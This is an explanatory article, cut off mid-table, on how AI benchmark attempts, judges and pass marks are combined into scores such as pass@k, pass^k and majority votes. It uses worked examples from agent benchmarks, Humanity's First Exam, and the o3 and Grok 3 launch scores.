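# How attempts, judges and pass marks are combined into claims about what AI can do

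## From single attempts to one reported number

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to test and score a model. The tasks can be programming problems, exam questions or customer-service requests. In safety testing, they can be steps towards something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer network. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, generate their words partly at random, so the same model may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Testers therefore often run each task several times, and where no program can check the work, they ask people or other AI models to judge it. Before publishing a claim such as "the model scores 60%" or "the model stays below the danger threshold", testers must choose a rule for combining the successes and failures into one number or verdict.

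Developers need such rules when they launch a model and quote scores to show customers what it can do. They also need them when they test for dangerous abilities, because their safety policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards or further review.

### Five places where testers combine results

An attempt, also called a trial, run or sample, is one complete try by a model at one task. A person, a second AI model or a program that runs checks first judges each attempt, and there may be more than one judge. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists the usual ways of combining several verdicts: requiring a minimum weighted total, requiring every judge to pass the attempt, or mixing the two.

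*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) scores attempts strictly. Its benchmark, Thinkingbox, gives AI agents (models that act through software tools as well as answering) 507 office tasks, such as processing a refund or updating an insurance claim. Each check yields 1 or 0 and the program multiplies the results, so an attempt fails if even one database record is wrong. Of 79,853 failed attempts by twelve models, 81% ended with an orderly closing message after the agent had changed something in the database. A laxer judge that checked only for those two things would have passed them.

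The second place is the set of repeated attempts at one task, where testers have the most choice. The third is the set of tasks, over which testers usually take a plain average. Even a plain average can seem more precise than it is. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows this with simulated data for twenty tasks, each attempted twenty times, with an average success rate of 48%. The standard error, the usual measure of how far such an average may stray by chance, is 7.3 percentage points, but it appears to be only 2.5 if the tester treats the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks. Repeating the same twenty tasks makes the result for those tasks more precise without giving any information about tasks that weren't included.

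Fourth, a developer may have several versions of a model, or several test setups (the software, tools and settings around the model), and report only the best result. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, did this openly with GPT-Neo, a free model that they compared with their own. They ran it at three temperatures, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of words, and reported its best result. The best temperature depends on the scoring rule. For one of their own models, 0.2 gave the best score on single attempts, while 0.8 was best when one success in a hundred attempts was enough, because more varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one.

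A developer can apply a pass mark to the final score or, much earlier, to each attempt as it is judged. *Claw-Eval* (2026), an agent benchmark, gives every attempt a graded score and counts it as a success at 0.75 or above. Moving the pass mark between 0.70 and 0.80 barely changes the benchmark's ranking of models. At 0.90, the Kendall correlation with the original ranking, a measure of how many pairs of models keep their order, drops to 0.74. Leaving ties aside, that means about one pair in eight has swapped places.

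### One success, every success, or the average

Three measures recur throughout the field. The first, pass@1, is the average share of single attempts that succeed. The at-least-once score, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. The every-time score, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), is the chance that all k succeed. If a model succeeds at a given task with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then for that task

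- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k = p^k

The every-time score and the at-least-once score are the same when a model gets one attempt. Anthropic uses the example of a model with a 75% success rate and three attempts. Its every-time score is 42%, and its at-least-once score is 98%. If an attacker gets k tries at tricking a model, the attacker's at-least-once score is 100% minus the every-time score of the model's defences.

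The at-least-once idea came out of research on programs that write programs. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) built a system that turned line-by-line descriptions into C++ code, and measured its "success rate at B", where B was the number of trials allowed. The system could compile candidate programs and run them against public test cases up to B times, but then had to submit one final program, which also had to pass hidden tests. A hundred trials raised the success rate from about 25% to 44.7%. Chen and colleagues, who introduced OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, credited pass@k to this work. In their version, a problem counts as solved if any of the k samples passes the tests, so the system doesn't have to choose a final program. On HumanEval, their set of 164 hand-written Python problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one sample and 70.2% with a hundred.

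Counting a task as solved if any one of several attempts succeeds is defensible for code, since a programmer with good tests can throw away the failures. A customer can't throw away a failure when an airline's AI agent cancels their flight by mistake. For this reason, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at the same task succeed. In its benchmark, a language model plays a shopper or an airline passenger, and an agent must serve the request within company policy. GPT-4o, then a leading model, succeeded on about 61% of single attempts in the retail tasks, but its chance of handling the same request correctly all eight times was about 25%.

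### Estimating the scores from a limited record

Nobody knows p. A tester has n attempts at a task, of which c succeeded. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items out of a, with C(a, b) = 0 when b is larger than a. The standard estimates for one task are

- pass@k: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k: C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Both formulas count groups. A record of n attempts with c successes contains C(n, k) different groups of k attempts, of which C(n − c, k) consist entirely of failures and C(c, k) entirely of successes. For example, ten attempts with three successes form 45 possible pairs. Both attempts failed in 21 pairs and both succeeded in 3, so at least one succeeded in 24. That makes pass@2 24/45, or 53%, and pass^2 3/45, or 7%. The tester calculates the score for each task and averages over the tasks. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per problem to estimate scores for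 k up to 100, because a score based on a single batch of k samples varies a lot from one batch to the next.

Putting the observed success rate straight into 1 − (1 − p)^k, instead of counting, gives a systematically low estimate. In the example, it gives 51%, which is a little low. Using the observed rate amounts to drawing k attempts from the record and putting each one back before the next draw. The same failure can then be drawn twice, taking the place of a different attempt that might have succeeded.

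A case small enough to work by hand shows the size of the error. Let the true success rate be one half, so that the true pass@2 is 75%, and let the tester make just two attempts:

- A quarter of the time both fail, and the shortcut gives 0%.
- Half the time one succeeds, and it gives 75%.
- A quarter of the time both succeed, and it gives 100%.

These average 62.5% when weighted by how often each happens. The group-counting formula gives 0%, 100% and 100%, which average 75% with the same weights, the right answer. Statisticians call an estimate unbiased when its average equals the true value. The shortcut overestimates the every-time score, averaging 37.5% in the same example against a true value of 25%. Chen and colleagues found that the shortcut still slightly underestimates pass@k even with more than five times as many samples as k. A developer who uses it can therefore get a better-looking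 pass@k score by taking more samples.

Some researchers knowingly accept the bias. Li and colleagues ran each Thinkingbox task twenty times and reported pass^20 by the shortcut, because the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with fewer than twenty successes and so hardly separates the weaker models. With n and k both at twenty, the unbiased figure is the share of tasks that a model solved every time. For Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, that was 68 of 507 tasks, or 13.4%, while the published pass^20 is 17.6%. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra it was 231 tasks, or 45.6%, against a published 46.9%. The shortcut raised Kimi K3's score by about four points and GPT-6 Astra's by about one, which didn't change their order.

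### Two models and three rankings

Two hypothetical models take the same test. Model A succeeds half the time on every task. Model B succeeds 95% of the time on half the tasks and never on the rest.

| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 50% | 47.5% |
| pass@10 | 99.9% | 50% |
| pass^10 | 0.1% | 29.9% |

The rows of the table differ only in how attempts are scored, not in the models. On single attempts, A and B nearly tie. If one success in ten tries is enough, A solves almost every task, since ten failures in a row at even odds happen about once in a thousand times. B gains almost nothing from the extra tries, because it was already nearly certain to solve half of the tasks and can't solve the other half in any number of tries. If all ten tries must succeed, A solves almost nothing, while B still succeeds on about 60% of the tasks it can do, which is 29.9% of the whole.

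The example also shows the error in a second shortcut, which is to put the average single-attempt score into the formula. B averages 47.5% on single attempts, so this method gives 99.8% for ten tries, but the true figure is 50%. As Milletarì and Kundu point out, for k above 1 the tester has to apply the formula to each task and then average the results, because averaging first gives a different quantity. A published average is therefore not enough to work out pass@k or pass^k, since it doesn't show how the successes are spread over the tasks.

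A and B differ in consistency, which can be measured directly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) average (2p − 1)² across tasks. A task on which the model always succeeds or always fails contributes 1, and a task it solves half the time contributes 0. By that measure A scores 0 and B about 0.9. A model that failed every task would also score 1, so the figure only makes sense next to a success rate. Pass@k with a large k discards most of the information about reliability. As k grows, according to *Beyond Pass@k* (2025), pass@k approaches the share of tasks on which the model has any nonzero chance of success.

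Real models come close to these caricatures. On Thinkingbox, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of single attempts and Kimi K3 in 57.4%, well within the margin of error. Kimi K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once in twenty attempts, while GPT-6 Astra solved only 71.0%. The order flips on the every-time score, where GPT-6 Astra gets 46.9% and Kimi K3 gets 17.6%. Kimi K3 therefore resembles Model A, and it does so again in *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a test of auditing work with eight runs per task. There it ties with another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, at 29% on a single run, but when all eight runs must succeed, GLM-5.2 scores 16% and Kimi K3 scores zero. In the same test, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 28% on a single run, far behind the 47% of xAI's Grok 4.6, but both score 18% when all eight runs must succeed. The best model there, Claude Opus 5.5, scores 87% if a task needs one success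 in eight runs, 69% on an average run, and 44% if all eight runs must succeed.

Whether a model has improved can also depend on the rule. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open-weight model, before and after extra training on Thinkingbox-style tasks. Its single-attempt success rate rose by 4 to 15 points in each of the five business areas. At pass@5 the difference was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, and at pass@20 it had almost vanished. The training most likely made the model more dependable on tasks it could already solve sometimes, but enabled it to solve few new ones.

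### Voting and choosing among answers

Pass@k assumes that someone can recognise a correct answer whenever one appears among the attempts. Two other rules start from the same batch of attempts but reduce it to a single answer before marking.

In a majority vote (maj@k or cons@k in score tables), the model answers k times and the marker grades only the most frequent answer. Haffoudhi, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026), in *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?*, count how many attempts gave each answer and take the one with the highest total, or the one that appeared first if there is a tie. Choosing the answer this way doesn't require an answer key, so users could do it themselves. The winning answer doesn't need a majority; four votes out of ten are enough if no other answer gets as many. The method needs answers that can match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters,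 and it raises a score only on questions where the right answer is already the model's most common one.

In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) let a model attempt each question five times, then labelled the question as within its ability or beyond it. One correct answer was enough for open-ended mathematics, but they required at least three for multiple-choice science because a guess is more likely to succeed there. Someone guessing at random among ten options has a 41% chance of being right at least once in five tries, but less than a 1% chance of being right at least three times.

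In best-of-n scoring, the model makes n attempts and one is selected, so the score depends on how the selection is made. Chen and colleagues compared two selection methods on Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training on self-contained functions. With a single attempt, Codex-S solved 37.7% of the HumanEval problems. With a hundred attempts, it solved 44.5% when the researchers submitted the attempt to whose words the model had given the highest average probability, and 77.5% when they selected using the same tests that determine the score. Both results can accurately be called "best of 100", though they differ by 33 points. The higher one is relevant to a user who has a reliable way of checking answers, such as a full set of software tests. A programmer who accepts one suggestion in an editor usually has no such check.

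### Several judges on one attempt

The arithmetic for combining judges' verdicts is the same as for combining attempts. Suppose five judges assess one piece of work, and each independently accepts it with probability 0.3. If one acceptance is enough (the any-judge rule), the work passes 83% of the time, which is 1 − 0.7^5. If at least three must accept, it passes 16% of the time. If all five must, it passes 0.2% of the time. The same work can therefore be likely to pass or almost certain to fail, depending on which rule the panel's organiser chooses.

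That calculation assumes the five judges decide independently. If they always thought alike, all three rules would give the same result, 30%. Real panels of AI judges lie somewhere in between. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges on the same items, where 0 would mean independence and 1 identical mistakes. That correlation makes the ten judges worth only about 3.5 independent ones, which matches the textbook formula for correlated observations, n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation). In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges carried the information of about 2.2 independent ones. The usual case for large panels rests on Condorcet's eighteenth-century theorem that a majority of independent voters, each better than chance, becomes almost certain to be right as the panel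 grows. Judges with shared blind spots are not independent, so their unanimity is weaker evidence than unanimity among independent judges would be.

Judges also differ in strictness. The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) uses three AI judges, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which passed 63.5%, 53.6% and 41.7% of the statements they checked. The benchmark passes a statement when at least two judges do. The overall pass rate would be at least 63.5% if one judge's approval were enough and at most 41.7% if all three had to approve, so the choice between those two rules would change the result by at least 21.8 percentage points, apart from any difference between the tested models.

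### The two errors of a pass mark

Any pass mark can produce two kinds of error. In a test for a dangerous ability, a false alarm puts a harmless model above the mark, and a missed danger puts a dangerous model below it. Moving the mark, or changing the rule that produces the score, trades one error for the other. Suppose five independent judges read a model's advice on a weapon and decide whether it would really help an attacker. Each judge says "yes" with probability 0.6 if the model has the ability and 0.3 if it doesn't.

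| Rule for raising the alarm | False alarm (harmless model) | Missed danger (dangerous model) |
|---|---|---|
| Any judge says yes | 83% | 1% |
| At least three say yes | 16% | 32% |
| All five say yes | 0.2% | 92% |

With judges this unsure, no row in the table has a low rate of both errors. Only better judges or more evidence could lower both at once. Until then, the tester has to decide which error is worse, which depends on what people will do with the result.

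Many safety tests are rule-out tests: a low score reassures the developer, and a high score calls for a closer look. A false alarm therefore leads to a second round of testing, and perhaps to a delayed launch or unnecessary safeguards. These burdens matter, and people will soon ignore a panel that raises the alarm over four in five harmless models. But most of the burdens fall on the developer, who can undo them later. If the test misses a danger, the model is released without the safeguards, the harm falls on people who had no say, and recalling the model may not repair it.

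Crediting a model with an ability it lacks is a false alarm in a safety test, where it matters less than overlooking an ability the model has. In an advertisement it matters more, because customers pay for and rely on something that fails them, while overlooking an ability loses the developer some sales.

Averages don't show that some errors are more serious than others, since they count every error alike. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still have a good average. They cite aviation, where the American regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours and states that target separately from any measure of ordinary performance.

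Each kind of error also has to be measured separately. Li and colleagues used two AI judges to look for invented facts in 19,390 messages from the simulated customers in their benchmark. The judges flagged 1,227 messages and cleared 18,106. Two people then reviewed 60 of the flags. One confirmed 32 and the other 30, so about half were false alarms. They also reviewed 60 of the clearances and agreed with all of them, but finding no errors in a sample of 60 is still compatible with an error rate of up to 6%. Among 18,106 clearances, that would be almost 1,100 missed inventions, nearly as many as the messages flagged.

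## Humanity's First Exam: the same answers scored at least once and every time

On 24 November 2026 Google DeepMind released a test of questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) argues that most benchmarks look for the hardest things a model can do and so hide its failures on elementary tasks. On the same set of answers, the five best models score 100% when one right answer to a question is enough and average 85.8% when every answer to it must be right.

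### Sixteen answers to a family

The exam has 544 prompts, 316 with an image and 228 with text only. They cover 20 elementary skills, such as counting objects, adding small numbers and following a formatting instruction. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with a seed question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, some leading and others cheaper and faster. Each model answered each prompt six times, without web search or the ability to run code.

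The every-time score is called family pass^4. A model earns it, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, which makes sixteen correct answers. If its chances of success on the four prompts are p1, p2, p3 and p4, and the attempts are independent, then

- family pass^4 = (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^4

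The at-least-once score, family pass@4, also allows four attempts at each prompt. Faisal describes it as solving a family at least once, which could mean either of two things:

- one right answer anywhere among the sixteen: 1 − [(1 − p1)(1 − p2)(1 − p3)(1 − p4)]^4
- at least one right answer to each prompt: the product of 1 − (1 − p)^4 over the four prompts

A model that always gets three of the prompts right and gets the fourth right half the time averages 87.5% on single attempts. Its family pass@4 is 100% on the first reading and 94% on the second, and its family pass^4 is 6%.

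Each prompt has six recorded answers and the rule needs four, so the scores are most likely the share of possible groups of four answers that are all correct, as in the standard estimate of pass^k. The published figures fit this, since the best score, 92.4% of 136 families, isn't a whole number of families. Under that method, a prompt with five right answers out of six earns only a third of the credit, because 5 of the 15 possible groups of four don't include the wrong answer.

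OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on family pass^4. On family pass^4, Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between family pass@4 and family pass^4 the Family Reliability Gap. It ranges from 7.6 to 80.1 points across the 18 models, and nearly all of that variation comes from family pass^4, the every-time score. Among the twelve models in their main chart, family pass@4 ranges only from 98.5% to 100%.

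The margins of error are wide because the exam has only 136 families and the four prompts in each family resemble each other. Kelly and colleagues properly account for this by redrawing whole families at random 10,000 times to estimate uncertainty (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). By a rough calculation, Gemini 4 Carbon's margin is six or seven points either way, about as large as its lead over Claude Fable 5.2.

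Some coverage applied an even stricter rule. Techkoll's headline, *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026), translates from Swedish as "none of 18 AI models answered right every time". That is true if a model has to pass every family, but this rule gives all 18 models the same result. Techkoll also wrote that not even GPT-6.2 Astra can answer correctly sixteen times in a row, but the model did so on more than nine in ten families.

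### Random mistakes would have looked worse

A model that made the same number of mistakes at random would have dropped much further than from 97.8% to 92.4%, so the drop is less of a sign of erratic behaviour than it looks. The table shows how the family pass^4 of a model that answers 97.8% of prompts correctly depends on where its mistakes fall.

| Where the wrong answers fall | Calculation | Family pass^4 |
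|---|---|---|
| At random over all answers | 0.978^16 | 70.1% |
| On certain prompts, which the model always misses, scattered at random over the families | 0.978^4 | 91.5% |
| On certain families, which the model always misses entirely | 0.978 | 97.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra's real result | | 92.4% |

GPT-6.2 Astra is far from the first row. It gave 3,264 answers (544 prompts, six times each), and about 72 were wrong. Scattered at random, those 72 would have fallen in about 56 of the 136 families. If the scoring counts groups, a single wrong answer loses a family at least two thirds of its credit, and Astra lost credit equal to about ten whole families. Its wrong answers would then have fallen in at most about fifteen families, and with fifteen the average would be nearly five in each.

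The same pattern is weaker in the other leading models. Gemini 4 Carbon's single-attempt score must be between about 96% and 96.8%, given its place among the top five. If its mistakes fell at random at that rate, its family pass^4 would be 52% to 59%, but it scored 80.5%.

So the failures cluster, but the scores don't show whether a model repeatedly misses the same prompts or occasionally misses each of several related prompts. Astra's 92.4% is close to the second row of the table, which suggests repeated misses on the same prompts. However, if its 100% on family pass@4 means that it answered every prompt correctly at least once, its mistakes must be clustered across related prompts.

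Part of the Family Reliability Gap is arithmetic, since sixteen chances to make a mistake will produce a gap for any imperfect model. If mistakes were random, a model would need 99.5% on single attempts to reach Astra's every-time score of 92.4%. A model at 90% would have an every-time score of about 18.5%, roughly the result of the weakest model in the exam. An 80-point gap therefore sounds more alarming than "wrong about one time in ten", though that error rate could produce it. The size of the gap also doesn't measure how random a model is. Among models with equal single-attempt scores, the one with the most scattered mistakes has the largest gap, but a weaker model can have a large gap because it makes more mistakes.

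Clustering changes what a user can do about errors. If a model fails at random 2.2% of the time, asking three times and taking the majority answer cuts the error rate to about 0.14%. If it always misses the same 2.2% of questions, the vote changes nothing, and three matching wrong answers may even reassure the user. But when errors are clustered, a user can learn which kinds of question the model gets wrong and avoid using it for them. In this exam those are mostly questions that depend on seeing, and Kelly and colleagues attributed 73% of wrong answers to visual perception. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects 23%. Image prompts are 58% of the exam, so wrong answers were at least twice as common per image prompt as per text prompt. Longer reasoning also helped far less with images than with text and symbols.

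Rojas warns that a model that scores 96% to 98% on single tries can still fail most multi-step jobs. Failure becomes more likely than success at 17 steps for a model scoring 96%, and at 35 steps for one scoring 98%. These figures assume that the steps are all different and as error-prone as the exam's questions. If a job repeats one kind of step, the model will nearly always succeed or nearly always fail, depending on whether it is weak at that step.

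### A filter that keeps the questions models miss

Kelly and colleagues wrote new seeds for the exam in May and June 2026 and gave each one four times to a panel of five models that were current then: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, and the Pro and Flash-Lite versions of Gemini 3.1. They kept a seed only if at least one model got it wrong at least once, so the exam's questions are not a fair sample of easy questions.

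This is an at-least-once rule applied to failures. With twenty answers per seed, and assuming independent errors, a question that the panel misses 5% of the time has a 64% chance of getting in. The chance falls to 18% for a question missed 1% of the time and 2% for one missed 0.1% of the time. The rule therefore excludes most questions that models handle well.

Kelly and colleagues say they did this to avoid saturation, by removing tasks that models had already mastered. A benchmark on which every model scores 100% can't compare models or show progress. They also wanted failures that would matter to ordinary people. They started from widely shared social-media posts about elementary AI blunders, and required each seed to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise, and shocking when a leading model gets it wrong.

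These are good reasons for a test meant to find weak spots, but they limit what the scores can mean. The exam shows that leading models still fail some questions that people find easy, even on fresh runs months after the filter and in newer models than those on the panel. It doesn't show how often models fail on easy questions in general. Suppose the filter threw out nine seeds for every one it kept, and GPT-6.2 Astra would have passed all the missing families. Its family pass^4 on the unfiltered set would then be 99.2% instead of 92.4%. The real rejection rate could be much higher or lower. Scoring a random batch of unfiltered seeds alongside the exam would be an inexpensive way to measure the general failure rate.

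Faisal's summary that the best AI "still fails nearly one family in twelve" is right about the exam but would be wrong if applied to everyday use. "Reliability floor" is a fair name for the result if it means performance in an area where someone has already found problems.

The filter may also favor OpenAI's models in the ranking. Google and Anthropic each had two models on the panel and OpenAI had one, so only four of the twenty answers that could get a question onto the exam came from an OpenAI model. If a company's new models share the blind spots of its old ones, the exam covers fewer of OpenAI's blind spots than of Google's or Anthropic's. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol have the two highest single-attempt scores. They may be better models, but the makeup of the panel could also have helped them.

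In Humanity's First Exam, "easy for humans" means that most people get a question right, which is a lower standard than the one the models had to meet. For every seed in the final set, at least three of four human raters gave the right answer, and Faisal reports that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The top models scored 96% to 98%, even though the filters removed questions that were hard for people and questions that were easy for models. If the raters' average refers to the final seeds, more than a third of those seeds had one rater who answered incorrectly. A person who was right 90.8% of the time and made mistakes at random would get sixteen out of sixteen only about 21% of the time, though people's mistakes surely cluster too, and nobody tested the raters sixteen times.

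### Agents fail on the same tasks again and again

Kelly and colleagues used only questions that a model answers in a single reply, so that the results would reflect the model rather than the tools around it. They consider reliability equally critical for agents, and name τ-bench and its 2025 successor among the few leading benchmarks that measure consistency over repeated runs. An agent's task involves many steps and changes to real records, so success rates are much lower to begin with.

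The same test for randomness works on agents. The table shows published results from τ-bench, FinancialAuditBench and Thinkingbox. The fourth column shows what the every-time score would be if the agent had the same chance of success on each task and its attempts were independent.

| Benchmark and model | Attempts | Single attempt | Every attempt, if random | Every attempt, found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
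| τ-bench retail, GPT-4o (2024) | 8 | 61% | 2% | 25% |
| FinancialAuditBench, Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 | 69% | 5% | 44% |
| FinancialAuditBench, GLM-5.2 | 8 | 29% | below 0.01% | 16% |
| FinancialAuditBench, Kimi K3 | 8 | 29% | below 0.01% | 0% |
| Thinkingbox, GPT-6 Astra | 20 | 58.3% | below 0.01% | 45.6% |
| Thinkingbox, Kimi K3 | 20 | 57.4% | below 0.01% | 13.4% |

Except for Kimi K3 on the audits, every agent does far better than it would if its failures were random. The difference is most extreme for GPT-6 Astra. Tasks that it completed on all twenty attempts account for 78% of its successes on Thinkingbox, so the tasks almost divide into those it can do and those it can't. A business could give it the first set and keep the second for its staff. Kimi K3 has nearly the same average, but the business could safely give it far fewer tasks.

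A perfect record over a few attempts doesn't rule out a substantial failure rate. At the usual 95% confidence level, a task with twenty successes in twenty attempts could still have a failure rate of up to 14%. Humanity's First Exam has six answers per prompt, and six successes out of six leave room for a failure rate of up to 39%. A company that handles the same request ten thousand times a month needs to test it with many more attempts than any of these benchmarks used, at least if a failure is expensive.

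### Who can live with retries

Kelly and colleagues name three kinds of work that need high confidence in every run: automated workflows, time-sensitive tasks and tasks of critical importance. In all three, no one catches the error in time. An agent that issues refunds or changes medication records does this kind of work. So does a phone that counts the steps ahead for a blind person, who can't check the answer by looking.

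Retries are good enough when a reliable check catches the model's wrong answers before anyone acts on them. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) gives an example from Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks in a required order. GPT-4's first plans were valid for 40 of 100 problems, which is too unreliable for someone who has to act on the first plan. At that rate, five independent tries and a perfect checker would give a 92% chance of getting a valid plan.

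Few checkers are perfect. In the same example GPT-4 also acts as the evaluator, so the designer needs to know how often it accepts bad plans and how often it rejects good ones. Suppose it accepts every good plan and one bad plan in ten. If the system keeps trying until the evaluator accepts something, 13% of the accepted plans will be bad, and allowing more retries won't lower that figure.

Clustering of failures on the same puzzles weakens the case for retries further, because the 92% figure holds only if a failed puzzle is as likely as any other to be solved on the next try. If GPT-4 solved the same 40 puzzles every time and never the other 60, five tries would still solve 40. A user who plans to rely on retries should check how often a second attempt at their own tasks succeeds after the first has failed. That rate can be close to zero even when the average success rate and the at-least-once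 score on someone else's benchmark are both high.

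## Launch scores of Grok 3, o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra

A launch score can depend on far more attempts than a customer will get, or on software that a rival's model didn't have. This happened with OpenAI's o3 in December 2024, xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. In each case there was also a less flattering number for the same test.

### o3 in preview and on sale

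o3 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI announced it on 20 December 2024 with scores on two difficult tests. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. ARC-AGI-1, from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of puzzles in which coloured grids change according to a hidden rule. The test taker sees a few examples, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid.

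ARC-AGI-1 allows two answers per puzzle and gives credit if either is exactly right, so its scores are at-least-once scores with two attempts. But a model can produce any number of drafts before submitting those two answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives figures for two runs on the same 100 private puzzles. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

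| | Smaller run | Larger run |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Estimated cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |

Both runs averaged about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the larger run used more samples but not longer ones. It cost about $453,000 more and solved about twelve more puzzles, or about $38,000 per extra puzzle, compared with the roughly $5 per puzzle that ARC Prize had paid people.

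Only two answers could count towards o3's 87.5%, so some method that didn't know the solution had to choose them from the 1,024 samples. A correct answer elsewhere among the samples didn't count. ARC Prize could only speculate about how o3 worked, and presumed that a second model rated the candidates. The score is therefore a legitimate result for the whole system at the price of that run. The run cost far more than the $10,000 limit for ARC Prize's public leaderboard, which only the smaller run met.

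OpenAI released o3 to customers in April 2025, with a choice of low, medium or high reasoning effort. On the same private puzzles, it scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). At high effort, it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles before failing or running out of time. Its high-effort score is 82% if unanswered puzzles are excluded and about 30% if they count as failures. ARC Prize kept this result off the leaderboard because the puzzles answered first were easier for the model.

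The drop on FrontierMath was proportionally larger. OpenAI had announced a score of just over 25% in December, when no other model reached 2%. Epoch AI tested the released o3 and got about 10%. OpenAI's December results had also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's (Wiggers, 2025, *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower on a benchmark than the company initially implied*, TechCrunch).

This is partly because customers got a different model. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had tuned the released o3 for chat and product use. It hadn't trained this version directly on ARC-AGI puzzles, whereas it had trained the preview on three quarters of the public training set. Customers also got less computing per question than the preview had used.

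The ARC-AGI-1 puzzles stayed the same, so they don't explain o3's fall from 87.5% to 53%. The preview lost about 12 of those 34.5 points when it went from 1,024 samples to 6. The other 23 or so reflect the new model, its different training and any further cut in computing. Separating these effects would require running the old model on the new settings, which nobody outside OpenAI could do.

The FrontierMath problems also changed. OpenAI had used 180, and Epoch AI used 290. The released model's 10% score on the larger set equals 29 problems. If the larger set contains the smaller one, then even if all 29 were among the original 180, the model would have scored only 16% on the original set. The new problems therefore can't account for the whole fall from 25%.

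### Sixty-four votes for Grok 3

Two months after the o3 announcement, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 3 with scores on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students in which every answer is a whole number. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reports that Grok 3 scored 93.3% on the 2025 contest "with our highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)". The model answered each problem 64 times, and the marker graded its most frequent answer.

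xAI's chart put this beside single-answer scores for rival models. Grok 3's own single-answer score was 77.3%, well below the 93.3 that made the headlines, as Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025) pointed out.

| Model | One answer | Vote over 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini, high effort | about 87% | not in the chart |
| OpenAI o1 | 79% | not in the chart |
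| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |

Grok 3 ranks first of these three models if its score from a 64-answer vote is compared with the others' single-answer scores, and last if all three are scored on a single answer. Wiggers reports in *Did xAI lie about Grok 3's benchmarks?* (2025) that OpenAI employees complained that xAI had left out o3-mini's score under the same 64-answer vote. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts in the past.

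That reply was only partly fair, because OpenAI's charts had compared its own models with each other. Mixing the two rules in such a chart can exaggerate progress, but it can't misrank a competitor. xAI had at least named its method, so readers who understood "cons@64" could tell that the comparison was uneven, but they couldn't correct it without the missing score for o3-mini.

### Why more votes can help or hurt

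In a majority vote, the model starts afresh on every attempt, and a program counts the final answers, ignoring the reasoning behind them. Suppose the model gives the right answer to a question 50% of the time, one wrong answer 30% of the time and another 20% of the time. Over many attempts, each answer's share of the votes settles near its probability. After 1,000 attempts, the right answer should lead by about 200 votes, and luck typically shifts that lead by only a few dozen. The expected lead grows in proportion to the number of attempts, while the effect of luck grows only with the square root, so with enough votes the right answer is almost certain to win.

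By the same argument, voting makes the model more likely to fail if its most frequent answer is wrong. If the first two probabilities are swapped, so that the right answer has 30% and a wrong one has 50%, failure becomes almost certain as the number of votes grows. The table shows the chance that the vote produces the right answer, with ties going to whichever answer came first.

| Chance of each answer | 1 vote | 3 votes | 64 votes |
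|---|---|---|---|
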